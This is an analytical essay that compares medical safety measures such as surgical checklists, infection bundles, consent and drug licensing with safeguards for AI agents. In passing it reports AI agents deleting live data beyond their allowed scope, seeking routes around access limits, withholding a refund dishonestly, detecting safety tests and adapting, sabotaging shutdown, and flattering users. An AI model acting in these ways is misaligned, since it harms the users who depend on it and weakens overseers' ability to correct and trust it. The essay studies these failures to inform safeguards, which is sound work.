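The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team members confirm who the patient is and which operation they are doing, ask about allergies, check that antibiotics were given on time, and count the sponges.

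Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tried a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% of the 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced to 0.8% of the 3,955 who had it afterwards. Complications fell from 11% to 7%. Harvard University's *surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) quotes the senior author, surgeon Atul Gawande, urging that there be "no time wasted" in introducing checklists. Four countries already had national checklist programmes.

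The study had no control group, so any other improvement in those hospitals over the same months would have looked like an effect of the checklist. Besides introducing the checklist, the project's leaders told each hospital where its care had fallen short, helped train the staff and visited every site. In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

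Ontario then provided a much larger test. From July 2010, the province made hospitals publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after, across 101 hospitals and more than 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, differences that chance could explain.

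If the checklist had cut deaths in Ontario by a third, as it seemed to in the rich-country hospitals, the rate would have dropped to about 0.47%. Ontario's figures are precise enough to make that very unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller benefit. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would easily justify a few minutes of talking. This study also compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, so it could have missed a real effect or shown a false one.

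In early 2013, almost all of the large community hospitals self-reported 99% or 100% compliance with the checklist. But a team can tick every box while nobody is listening. Compliance is a surrogate outcome, and making hospitals publish it gave them a reason to raise the number whether or not they improved the surgery.

Urbach and colleagues point out, however, that results were closer to the original ones in programmes that also trained the surgical team or used several checklists in a broader safety system. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order and saw complications fall from 19.9% to 11.5%. But *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found no consistent benefit. From this evidence, I think that a checklist helps teams that use it seriously, and that a law can't make them do so.

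An agent that asks for confirmation before an irreversible step uses a similar safeguard, which can fail in a similar way. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and 1 request in 1,000 is a mistake. The user sees a bad request about once every 20 days, after approving nearly a thousand good ones, and has probably stopped reading them by then. If the agent asks only before irreversible steps, perhaps twice a week, the user is more likely to read each request.

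An agent told to confirm dangerous steps also has to recognise which steps are dangerous. The one at PocketOS apparently mistook what it was deleting for part of a practice copy, so such a rule might not have helped. A hosting company can build the confirmation into its own system, so that it appears whether or not the agent recognises the danger. The company could show the prompt to a random half of users and compare how much data each half loses. Counting how often people click "approve" would repeat Ontario's mistake of measuring compliance instead of outcomes.

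### Taking out the line, taking back the token

Central lines run into large veins and can let bacteria into the blood. *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) followed 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, through a programme to prevent these infections. According to NEJM Clinician, staff followed five steps, often called a bundle: they washed their hands, used full sterile coverings, cleaned the skin with chlorhexidine, avoided the vein in the groin and removed lines that patients no longer needed.

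Within three months, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of line use to zero. The average rate, which a few units with high rates can pull up, had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

This study had no control group either, but better evidence followed. *Explaining Matching Michigan* cites a randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend, and concludes that the effect was probably real. *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* reports that a Spanish programme in 192 units halved the risk in 18 months. The results in England were less convincing, because infections were already falling and joining the programme didn't clearly speed up the fall.

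The bundle probably did better than the surgical checklist because all five steps targeted one well-understood route of infection, and because the units counted infections as well as completed steps. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* also describes the teams in charge, which each included a senior manager, an infection specialist, and a doctor and a nurse who led the work on the ward. Hospitals that copied only the list left out much of this.

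Giving agents narrow permissions closely resembles removing unneeded lines from patients, because an access token is also a way in that may stay open after anyone needs it. If PocketOS's token had only allowed managing web domains, the agent's command would have failed. Unlike a checklist, this safeguard works even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

Backups and an undo period limit the damage when permissions fail. If permissions let through 1 bad deletion in 20 and the backup fails 1 time in 20, only 1 bad deletion in 400 does permanent damage. But this assumes the two fail independently. PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its data, so one command deleted both. A company also needs to practise restoring its data, because a backup may not work, as happened to the makers of *The Challenge Sverige*.

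The main weakness of narrow permissions is that they are inconvenient. An agent that keeps stopping for lack of access annoys its user, who may then give it a token that grants access to everything. The agent may also look for another way in, as agents did in the experiments by Jha and colleagues. Hospitals could check whether their effort was working by dividing infections by days of line use. A hosting company could similarly count the deletions that customers ask it to reverse per million deletions that agents make.

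### Who reports a mistake?

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence. NASA can't punish them, and a pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional breach of the rules. Health systems borrowed the idea that people report more when they fear blame less. Britain's national reporting system received 135,247 reports about surgery in one year, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*.

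Incident reports from staff can reveal a hazard nobody had thought of, such as two drugs in nearly identical bottles. Showing that the reports make patients safer overall is much harder, because they help only if somebody reads them and then changes something. They also don't measure how common harm is, because staff report so little of it.

AI companies have more to lose from an embarrassing report than a legally protected nurse does. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software-sharing service. OpenAI has also not said whether it told EU officials about a breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute partly attributes this to uncertainty about what the law covers, and wants stronger incentives for voluntary reporting. The UK's AI Security Institute set a better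 example by publishing an account of its own accident and the changes it made.

An agent has no career to protect, so a company could ask it to report every mistake it makes. But as with the PocketOS confession, its report would give the company a reason to read the logs but couldn't replace them.

### When everyone is responsible

Several agents often share a job, and each may assume that another is checking the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers on the same tasks. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

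Teams of agents generally put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less with two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a model's behaviour alone is a poor guide to how it behaves in a team, and good results on one task do not reliably carry over to another.

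The researchers tried several remedies. Having agents criticise one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped some models but not others. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anybody's files, worked better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. On the sepsis task, it brought teams back to about the level of single agents.

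The transcripts suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and those that found a problem were more likely to leave it to somebody else. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task.

The study measured safety in sepsis by counting only missed cases, so software that treated every patient would have scored perfectly. A cautious single agent is a reasonable standard when a missed case is fatal, but the history of Korean thyroid surgery shows that more treatment is not always safer. The study used only Anthropic's models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic.

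The finding still fits the Michigan programme, which put a named doctor and nurse in charge on each ward. It transfers less well to a safety lead that is a copy of the same model, because that lead may share the other agents' blind spots and can't answer to the people it harms. A company that names a lead agent should therefore name a person as well.

### Asking first, and doing less

Informed consent means that a doctor explains a treatment's purpose, risks and alternatives, and the patient may refuse. The company that hoped to sell thalidomide in the United States gave samples to more than 1,000 doctors, and many of their patients could not give informed consent because they never learned that the drug was experimental. A 1962 law required researchers to get consent in most drug trials.

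Consent protects people only if they understand what they are agreeing to. In trials, patients who used decision aids, such as leaflets and videos that set out the options, knew more and judged the risks more accurately than patients who didn't. Permission screens for agents rarely give users that understanding. For example, a user can't tell from "Allow access to your files" that the agent could empty the folder. A more useful screen would state the worst thing the agent could do with the access and whether anyone could reverse it.

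Consent to a goal isn't consent to every means of reaching it. A surgeon with permission to remove an appendix may not also remove a healthy gallbladder because it might cause trouble later. An agent that rewrites working files while fixing a bug oversteps in much the same way. Consent also fails to protect outsiders, such as the people collecting hire cars after the PocketOS deletion.

One remedy for overtreatment is deprescribing, which means reducing or stopping drugs that probably do a patient more harm than good. In a Canadian trial, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2014) sent older people who had taken sedatives for a long time a booklet explaining the drugs' risks and how to come off them gradually. Six months later, 27% had stopped, compared with 5% of those who hadn't received the booklet.

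The Choosing Wisely campaign, which began in the United States in 2012, relied more on doctors than the sedative booklet did. Medical societies published lists of tests and treatments to question, such as scans for simple headaches. Rosenberg and colleagues (2015) tracked seven of the listed services in insurance records. Two became slightly less common, two became more common and the other three hardly changed. Publishing good advice evidently wasn't enough when doctors still had the same reasons to order the tests. The sedative booklet, by contrast, went to the people taking the drug and gave them a way to stop.

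For agents, the equivalent of deprescribing is a regular review of which tasks, permissions and automatic schedules a company still needs. A general instruction to "avoid unnecessary changes" is more like Choosing Wisely, and I expect it to have about as much effect as those lists. Stopping also needs care. Patients who quit sedatives suddenly can have seizures, and a company that switches off an agent after its staff have forgotten how to do the work may have nobody who can take over.

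### Licensing a model like a drug

Some people want governments to approve powerful AI models before release, as they do drugs. In June 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposed regulation modelled on aviation. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for a law on frontier models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises them, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the length of the proposed wait. The table compares the five principles with American drug licensing.

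| | Drugs | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| What the test is for | Whether the drug is safe and works for a stated use | Dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Who does the testing | Mostly the company, with the regulator checking its data | Government agencies or outside testers they license |
| Power to refuse | No sale without approval | Government could block a release, or training and internal use |
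| Access to the company | Inspections of factories and trial sites | Evaluators inside the company, with access much like an employee's |
| After release | The company must report serious side effects | The company must disclose serious incidents |
| Pace | Large trials wait for the results of small ones | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next, and limits on the industry's pace |

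The proposals are stricter than drug licensing about who does the testing, since Merck ran the Vioxx trials itself, but their tests cover a narrower range of harms. A model could pass every test for weapons and loss of control and still delete a customer's database, because those tests don't measure whether it does ordinary jobs safely. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using each new model for research on improving future ones, but a wait that short would reveal only quick failures.

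The power to refuse approval is an important safeguard. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in 1960, the law let a new drug go on sale unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the clock each time. She was still asking when reports arrived from Germany linking the drug to birth defects. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962.

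The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an AI framework that resembles US drug law before 1962. A US government agency would have to test each frontier model but couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The institute warns that the strength of such a requirement depends on the agency's staff and tools. An agency with too few testers would approve models by default.

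David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because, he argues, large companies can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, while firms that make small custom models cannot. This is a real problem with licensing, since a $5 million test is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could put a startup out of business. How far the objection applies depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's principles concern frontier models, which few startups train. As VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download and alter them. If the law covered small models for that reason, more companies would bear the costs Sacks worries about.

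Capture more often means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. AI developers could steer a regulator towards tests they already pass. On Holman's account, the makers of the heart-rhythm drugs similarly got the measure they wanted from the FDA. In September, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's earlier essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objecting to the industry policing itself and pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei agrees in the November essay that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it is a good reason for somebody else to choose the tests.

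Licensing also relies on two properties of drugs that AI models lack. A drug stays the same after approval unless its maker gets permission to change the formula. Developers update models often, and a user can change what a model is able to do by connecting it to a payroll system, for example. The FDA already approves some planned changes in advance for medical devices that contain AI, and a regulator could do the same for models, but it can't foresee everything that users will connect. A drug also can't detect that it is in a trial, while recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found this with its own models.

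Limits on what an agent can access work even if the model changes or behaves dishonestly in a test. A token that can only manage web domains can't be used to delete a database, whichever model sends the command. These limits don't prevent bad advice, which requires no access, so models would still need testing before and after release.

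## Do these precedents overstate or understate the risk of AI accidents?

Flecainide, Scared Straight and CFCs are famous because they went wrong. Historians rarely write about a heart drug that works as expected. A collection of disasters can show how well-meant help does harm, but not how often, and anyone who has just read about a dozen of them will probably guess too high. The base rate is a better guide because it measures how often something happens across all comparable cases, including those nobody remembers.

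### How much of medicine turns out to be wrong?

In 2013 the American doctor Vinay Prasad and his colleagues published a review of ten years of articles in a major medical journal. According to *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, 27% of the articles tested something doctors were already doing. Of those tests, 40% found evidence that doctors should stop, 38% upheld the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

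A 40% reversal rate among tested practices doesn't mean that 40% of all practices are wrong, because large trials are expensive and researchers tend to run them on practices that somebody already doubts. Nobody withholds insulin from people with type 1 diabetes to check that it works. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 common practices are useless, and researchers test 50 of those and 75 of the 900 good ones. Then 50 of the 125 tests, or 40%, end in a reversal, although only 10% of all the practices are useless. The reversal rate can also understate the problem, since a bad practice that everybody trusts may go untested for decades.

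Other reviews have found lower rates. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* identified 396 reversals among about 1,640 randomised trials of established practices, or 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 among 495 in cancer journals, or 13%. Some of these reversals may not hold up. Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, confirmed only 53% of the 396. For the others, the reviews were inconclusive or nobody had done one.

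Reversed medical practices are more often useless than deadly. Flecainide was a deadly one, but doctors also reversed course on regular home blood-sugar testing for people with type 2 diabetes who don't take insulin. The testing makes fingers sore, but its main harm is that it uses money that could have paid for something better.

New treatments also did slightly better than old ones, on average, in 743 trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute between 1955 and 2000. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* describes the study of these trials, by Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues. The new treatment was significantly better in 24% of the results. The researchers running the trials also weighed side effects, and they preferred the new treatment less often than the old one, in 41% of comparisons.

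These near-even odds partly reflect the rules for running trials. Doctors should assign treatments at random only when they are unsure which is better, and *When is it rational to participate in a clinical trial?* cites evidence that fewer than 3% of patients would agree to random assignment if one treatment had more than an 80% chance of being superior. Treatments that are clearly better or worse therefore seldom reach a large trial. An agent's proposal to reorganise how a company handles complaints is more like these contested treatments than a routine bug fix is, because somebody can test the bug fix by running the program. The agent's user should probably expect such a proposal to beat the existing system about half the time, at best.

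### How often does help backfire?

Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, counted harmful results among programmes meant to keep people out of crime. They sorted 645 measured effects on offending from 574 controlled studies in 15 systematic reviews. They counted an effect as harmful only if participants did significantly worse than the comparison group. The table shows the results for four kinds of programme and the total.

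| | Helped | No clear effect | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Boot camps | 4 | 34 | 5 |
| Drug courts | 71 | 78 | 5 |
| Mentoring | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| All 15 reviews | 232 | 391 | 22 |

The 22 harmful effects came from 22 different studies, or about 1 study in 26. The Cambridge-Somerville study isn't among them, because none of the 15 reviews included it. Mentoring, the closest match to what its counsellors did, had no harmful effects in 20 studies.

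The true rate of harm could be lower than 1 in 26. If none of the programmes had any effect, about 16 of the 645 results would still look significantly harmful by chance. Nineteen of the 22 studies that found harm hadn't assigned people at random, so the people in the programmes may have been more likely to offend from the start than those they were compared with. But the count can also miss harm. The table lists five of the seven Scared Straight trials as showing no clear effect, although the trials together give good evidence that the visits increased offending. And 15 of the 22 studies that found harm were unpublished, so anyone who read only journals would have missed most of them.

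Failing to help was far more common than doing harm, which is a reason for caution when somebody predicts that a reform will backfire. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Albert Hirschman called this prediction the perversity thesis and traced it through two centuries of attacks on the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state. It appeals to opponents of reform because it lets them share the reformers' goal and still reject the plan. Hirschman accepted that some reforms backfire, but he objected to critics who treated the worst result as nearly certain when it was one of several possibilities.

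People on both sides of the argument about AI predict that well-meant interventions will backfire. Somebody who cites Scared Straight as a reason to keep AI agents out of schools is making this prediction about the agents. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it about restrictions on AI development, warning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that these "could backfire" by depriving defenders of tools that attackers will build anyway. Either prediction may be right, but each needs evidence about the particular case.

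### How often are warnings false?

Despite Hirschman's point, Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, give a reason not to ignore warnings about new technology. They compared 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation with later scientific reviews and found only four clear false alarms. About a third of the cases involved real hazards, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In most of the remaining cases, no government had acted, the critics had considered only one of several dangers, or avoiding one danger would have created another.

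One of those four was a case of people doing harm while trying to help. In January 1976 a new strain of flu made 12 soldiers ill at a base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of a pandemic were clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. About 40 million Americans had the injection. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination campaign led to some deaths.

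Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their definition makes false alarms hard to find. A case counts only if a government acted and scientists are now highly confident that the suspected danger wasn't real. Such confidence is rare. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer. Their definition also leaves out the scare over autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Many British parents refused the vaccine, but no government restricted it.

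The choice of cases is a further problem. Most of the 88 came from a handful of books and other works, several by critics of regulation. Four in 88 is therefore the share of those complaints that held up under a strict test. The share of all precautionary rules that proved unnecessary is unknown, because nobody counted the rules. The result still has some force, since critics presumably chose cases they thought were strong, and about a third of the hazards turned out to be real.

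A regulator can take a warning seriously without banning anything. Nitrites protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, but in the 1970s researchers found that nitrites could form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. American officials continued to allow them but lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add an ingredient that blocks the reaction. A similar compromise is to let an AI agent work on a database without permission to delete it.

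### Why AI might be safer than the precedents

Engineers can test an agent on a copy of a system, read its logs and often undo what it did, none of which was possible with CFCs in the atmosphere. Narayanan and Kapoor add that institutions adapt. Steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants in the United States were once dangerous partly because companies could leave others to bear the consequences of poor safety, and regulation changed that. With self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo moved ahead of the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

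They also argue that organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved itself on less important ones. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they considered giving it more power.

This is a good account of how a careful organisation behaves, but the process can fail. PocketOS took the precaution of running its agent in a practice copy, yet the agent deleted live data that nobody had decided it was ready to work with. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, but a year later coding agents were working on live systems at companies including PocketOS and Amazon.

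Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as a case where institutions adapted badly, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble it and others to resemble transport. After a car crash, people can usually work out what failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act. A deleted database is more like a car crash, while slightly worse advice is closer to the harm from a social media feed, to which institutions have adapted much less well.

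In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition to AI won't be "smooth by default". They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and adapt to harm, but admit that governments have so far done little. They mainly discuss deliberate attacks, but a hospital that can restore its records after an attack can also restore them after an AI agent's mistake. Their case for optimism therefore depends on preparations that many organisations haven't made.

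### Why AI might be more dangerous

A low rate of harm is less reassuring when the same system acts many times. If 1 in 26 well-meant changes did harm, a town that started one programme would probably avoid harm, but a company whose agents made 1,000 changes to its operations should expect about 38 harmful ones. Copies of a model also share many of their errors, and developers replace models before careful studies of them are finished.

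Unlike a drug, an agent can also have the wrong aim. Flecainide killed people because doctors had a false belief about it. When Claude Opus 4.6 kept a customer's $3.50 in the vending-machine simulation, it already knew that withholding the refund was dishonest, so better information wouldn't have helped the customer. An agent can also look for another route when somebody blocks the first one, which a drug can't do.

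How much this adds to the danger depends partly on whether capable models fail erratically or keep pursuing the same wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the difference. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose an agent should pay a supplier $100. One agent pays $110 every time, and another pays $90 half the time and $110 the other half. The average squared error is 100 for both, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", so the first agent scores 0 and the second scores 1. They adapted this measure to multiple-choice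 questions and coding.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and found that error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. They concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody chose. As an example, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

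If Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper is right, the record of hospital errors is a fairly good guide to AI. But RobertM (2026) soon criticized its conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointing out that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that is scattered, not the total amount. A model that made almost no errors could still score close to 1 if those few were scattered. Such a score would do little to reassure someone worried about what a very capable model might do on purpose.

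In a reply under *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a member of Hägele's team apologised for a hastily written blog post about the research and said they had revised it. The team member defended the finding about longer tasks as extremely robust, and argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias because it would keep producing the same unwanted result. That is true only if the model acts on the goal during the test. A model that behaved well in every test and badly afterwards would add nothing to either part of the measured error. The revised post acknowledges that the method is limited when objectives are hidden.

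Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem with the measure. On multiple-choice questions, it counts all of a model's errors as variance if the model's most common answer is right. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore gets the maximum score for incoherence, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scores only 0.125. So the score can rise just because a model gets more questions right.

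Hägele and colleagues reported that larger models were sometimes more incoherent, especially on hard questions. Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the data, such as how often two attempts at a question disagree. On the hardest questions, the largest model was more consistent than the smallest in all three model families they examined, so the claim about size now looks weak.

The finding about longer tasks is better supported. Models get fewer of the long questions right, and by Graham's reasoning that should tend to lower the score, but the score rose. The cause is less clear, since a model may reason for longer because it is already confused. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* accepts the observation about length but argues that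 the paper groups together at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy.

Random and consistent errors call for different safeguards. Suppose an agent wrongly plans to delete a live disk in 1 job out of 100. Its user has it plan every job twice and proceeds only if the plans agree. If the mistakes are random and independent, both plans will contain the deletion in only 1 job out of 10,000. But if the agent always makes this mistake with one kind of disk, and 1 job in 100 involves such a disk, both plans will contain the deletion in all of those jobs and the check will miss it. Consistent mistakes are easier to reproduce and study, though, as happened with the dangers of flecainide after somebody ran a trial.

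### Disagreements about facts and about words

The precedents probably overstate how often a well-meant action does serious harm, and they may understate how much harm one mistake can do when a single model serves millions of people. Whether that second possibility concerns accidents depends on how "accident" is defined.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate accidents from misalignment, in which a system follows its design or instructions but these fail to capture what people wanted. On that definition, the flattering version of GPT-4o wasn't an accident, because it did what its training had rewarded. A broader definition that counts any unintended harm as an accident would include it. That definition would also include a future system that seized control of a power grid to reach a badly specified goal, which has no precedent in medicine. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of each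 of these events and still disagree about whether medical history understates the risk of AI accidents, if they define accidents differently.

Experiments can show that other disputes are about more than words. Graham and colleagues recount one in which researchers told models to work through a series of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. When other researchers made it clear in the instructions that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, most of the resistance disappeared, so much of what had looked like a wrong aim was the result of a confusing instruction.

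With enough access to companies' logs, researchers could also measure how often agents do harm compared with people doing the same jobs, whether an agent that fails on a long job fails the same way when it tries again, and how long companies take to fix a fault after the first report. They couldn't determine by measurement how sure we should be that a product is safe before we call a warning about it false. Hansen and Tickner set that standard high, which leaves more of the burden of proof on the people selling the product and less on the people who might get hurt.
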